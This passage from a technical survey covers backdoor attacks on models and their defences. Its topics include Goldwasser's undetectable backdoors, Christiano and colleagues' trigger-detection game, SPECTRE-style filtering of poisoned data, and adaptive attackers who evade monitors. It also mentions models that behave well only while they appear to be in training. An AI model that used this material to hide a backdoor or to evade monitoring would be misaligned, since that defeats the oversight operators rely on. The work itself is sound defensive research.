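- The bank could demand proof that the company trained the model as agreed. It would also need to supply the random numbers or verify them, since the backdoor can be in those alone.
- The bank could add random noise to each application and average the model's answers. This neutralises the backdoor if the key changes inputs by much less than the noise does, but a trainer who knows the amount of noise can plan for a larger change.

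Today's language models have many layers, and developers train all of them, so the stronger version doesn't directly apply. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the monitor's version of the problem, in which the defender also sees an input. They describe it as a game:

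1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and a function f that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

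The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles, since each is just a function that differs from the other on a few inputs.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c · d · ε, where d is the VC dimension of the set from which f and f* come and c is a constant. When that expression falls below one half, the defender can only guess. To win, the defender draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with the function received, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer. A small sample will probably miss the few inputs where the attacker changed the function's answer, so the new function usually gives the original one.

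Suppose d is 100. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, each sample can contain about 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits the error rate to about 0.15%. If it changes one answer in a thousand, each sample can contain only about 200 inputs, and the proof guarantees nothing.

This method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any set of functions that a computer can learn quickly, but that none exists for general programs of manageable size. The second result assumes that one-way functions exist, as does a form of obfuscation that makes any two programs with the same behaviour indistinguishable. In the proof, the attacker starts with a program whose answers look random. The backdoored version stores a wrong answer to the trigger separately. Obfuscation hides the separate storage, and the wrong answer looks as random as the others,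 so a fast defender can do almost no better than guessing.

One positive result, for decision trees, comes close to mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. An attacker who wants to change the answer on very few inputs usually has to put the change at the end of a long series of questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more questions. A defender can therefore flag any input that needs unusually many questions, without learning from examples.

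The same idea can fail for slightly more complex functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input, in which every pattern of values at each step occurs with probability at least 1/8 on random inputs. A monitor that checked each step separately would find nothing rare. In a rewritten formula with the same behaviour, one step is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Whether a monitor can detect an anomaly may therefore depend on how the model computes its output.

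These results don't establish what happens in trained neural networks. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated program, though it might hide a mechanism in a less formal sense. A defender may also have the training records. In the proof, anyone with the secret key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates only while it seems to be in training, but the positive results may not carry over to such a model. No one chooses its trigger at random, and a fresh function learned in a similar way might be just as deceptive.

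### When the reference data contain the attack

An attacker may also plant items among the defender's normal examples. Suppose 10% of a reference set is planted, and the planted items form a tight group five standard deviations from the mean of the clean items. They inflate the mean and spread used to compute an ordinary z-score, as a large hub does, so the centre of their group scores only 2.5. However far away the group is, its centre can never score above √((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the planted share, or 3 in this case.

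The extra spread is also a clue. If Δ is the vector from the clean mean to the planted mean, the covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ_mixture = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_planted + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along the line between the two groups. The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) looks for that line by finding the direction in which the activations of a model trained on suspect data vary most. It then removes the items furthest out along that direction and retrains the model. The proof requires the groups to be at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, which is about 11 when the planted share ε is 5% and 24 when it is 1%.

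The method fails if clean data vary more in some other direction. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of items are planted 8 units away along the second axis. The planted items raise the variance there to about 4, so the method still examines the first axis and may remove clean items.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, deal with this by first estimating what the clean data look like:

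1. They reduce the activations to a small number of dimensions.
2. They estimate the mean and covariance of the clean items with a robust method, which limits the influence of any small group.
3. They rescale the data so that the estimated clean variance is 1 in every direction.
4. They score each item, remove the highest scorers and retrain the model.

In the example, rescaling reduces the variance along the first axis to about 1 and leaves it at about 4 along the second, which exposes the planted items. Rescaling with the ordinary covariance matrix would not work, because that matrix is computed with the planted items included, so the variance would become exactly 1 in every direction.

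*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) describes a simple robust method for estimating a mean. The method finds the direction of greatest variance, discards the items that lie unusually far along it, and repeats until no direction has excessive variance. If the data follow a bell curve and the sample is large enough, the error of the robust estimates that SPECTRE uses depends on the share of planted items but not on the number of dimensions.

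Step 4 uses the quantum entropy score, which combines excess variance from several directions. Johnston and colleagues also found this score useful. In a test with 250 planted images, 97 remained in the data after scoring by the single direction of largest variance, 69 after scoring by overall distance, and 30 after scoring by quantum entropy.

In another test, Hayase and colleagues added between 16 and 1,024 planted images to a class of 5,000. With 125 planted images, the backdoor worked 63% of the time. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every number they tried, while the older method removed it only when there were about 512 or more planted images. With fewer, the older method sometimes made the backdoor stronger by discarding clean images.

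### Where robust estimation stops helping

The number of examples that robust estimation needs grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the share of planted examples. For 4,096 dimensions and a planted share of 5%, that is about 6.7 billion examples before any constant factor. Hayase and colleagues had 5,000 per class, so they reduce the number of dimensions first. Keeping too few can discard the direction that separates planted examples from clean ones, but the estimates become unreliable if too many are kept. In one case, keeping 60 made the method fail completely, so they added a procedure for choosing the number.

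The guarantee also assumes that clean data follow a bell curve, which a store of recipes, contracts and bug reports doesn't. The operator must also estimate what share of the data is planted. SPECTRE removes one and a half times the estimated number of planted items, so a serious underestimate would leave many of them in place. In an independent test, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE worked on some image collections but couldn't separate planted from clean items in another.

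If training never stops, a defence that misses a little of an attack in each round can eventually fail. *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that many participants train together without sharing their data. With 3% of participants malicious, every existing defence tested slowed the backdoor, and SPECTRE slowed it most. But each let a little through in every round, and over 12,000 rounds the attack's success rate approached 100% against all of them. Wang and colleagues add a second model, which they periodically retrain from scratch on filtered data, stopping before it can learn the backdoor. On handwritten characters, this reduced the attack's success rate by 95% to 99%.

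An operator could use the same robust estimates in a Mahalanobis monitor whose reference set might contain attacks. The estimates would help if the attacks formed a small, distinct group, but not if they were scattered among the clean items or made up most of the set.

### What still constrains an attacker?

An adaptive attacker has to lower the anomaly score without losing the harmful effect. Gowda's gradient coupling argument shows that the score and the effect can be tied together, though only under narrow conditions. Experiments give mixed results, as in Min and colleagues' tests with backdoors trained to evade their monitor. An operator therefore can't assume that hiding an attack from the monitor will greatly weaken it.

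Keeping the monitor secret makes attacks harder, but there is little evidence of how much harder. The detectors that failed against attackers who ignored them would have failed even if kept secret. Random noise protects Goldwasser and colleagues' bank only while the attacker underestimates how much the bank will add. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker knows the defender's method from the start, and the defence relies on a trigger that the attacker didn't choose. Secrecy is worth having, but an operator should expect to lose it eventually, especially if many employees or customers can see which requests the monitor blocks.

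There is better evidence for using detectors that rely on different signals. For example, functional attribution still caught the backdoor whose activations Lyons Keenan and colleagues had disguised. But the disguise was not designed to evade functional attribution. A fair test would let the attacker try to evade activation monitoring and functional attribution at once. Lyons Keenan and colleagues leave for future work how independent the two signals are and how well they work together.

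Multiplying detectors' miss rates doesn't give a reliable miss rate against an adaptive attacker. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of attacks chosen without regard to the detectors, but an adaptive attacker looks for attacks in that 1%.

Limits on repeated attempts matter because the chance that at least one will pass grows with each attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes reaches 63% after 100 attempts. If the operator closes an account at its first alarm, the attacker needs about 69 accounts for an even chance of one success. But with a 1% false-positive rate, 63% of ordinary users would also lose their accounts within 100 requests, so the operator would need a second check before closing any account. Wang and colleagues' experiment shows that repeated attempts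 can defeat a good filter, which is a reason to limit them but not evidence that a limit works. An attacker with a private copy of the model and the monitor can rehearse on it without any limit.

### What should an evaluation report?

Accidental shift, fixed attacks and adaptive attacks need separate figures, because a single average would hide the weakest result. For adaptive attacks, readers also need to know what the testers could use, such as the monitor's design, its threshold, its reference set or a working copy, because it is much harder to resist people who can run the monitor than people who know only that it exists.

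Error rates should come from a threshold that the testers fixed beforehand. Tramèr couldn't derive a useful robustness figure from papers that gave only an AUROC. Papers that gave both error rates allowed a rough limit:

robust error ≤ false-positive rate + miss rate + ordinary error rate

For one detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, so its results implied at least 56% accuracy under attack. The best classifier known at the time had 10% accuracy at the equivalent distance, which suggested that the attack used to test the detector was too weak. Authors can make this comparison before publishing.

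An evaluation should also state:

- Whether the inputs that passed still caused harm. An attack that escapes by becoming harmless isn't a miss.
- How many attempts the testers made, how much computing they used, and whether the success rate was still rising when they stopped. If it was, a more patient attacker would do better.
- How the monitor performs as the planted share of its reference data varies, including very small shares, and after many rounds of updating.
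- How many independent attacks each rate is based on. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true success rate for attempts of that kind could still be nearly 6%, and the test sets no limit for kinds of attack that nobody tried.
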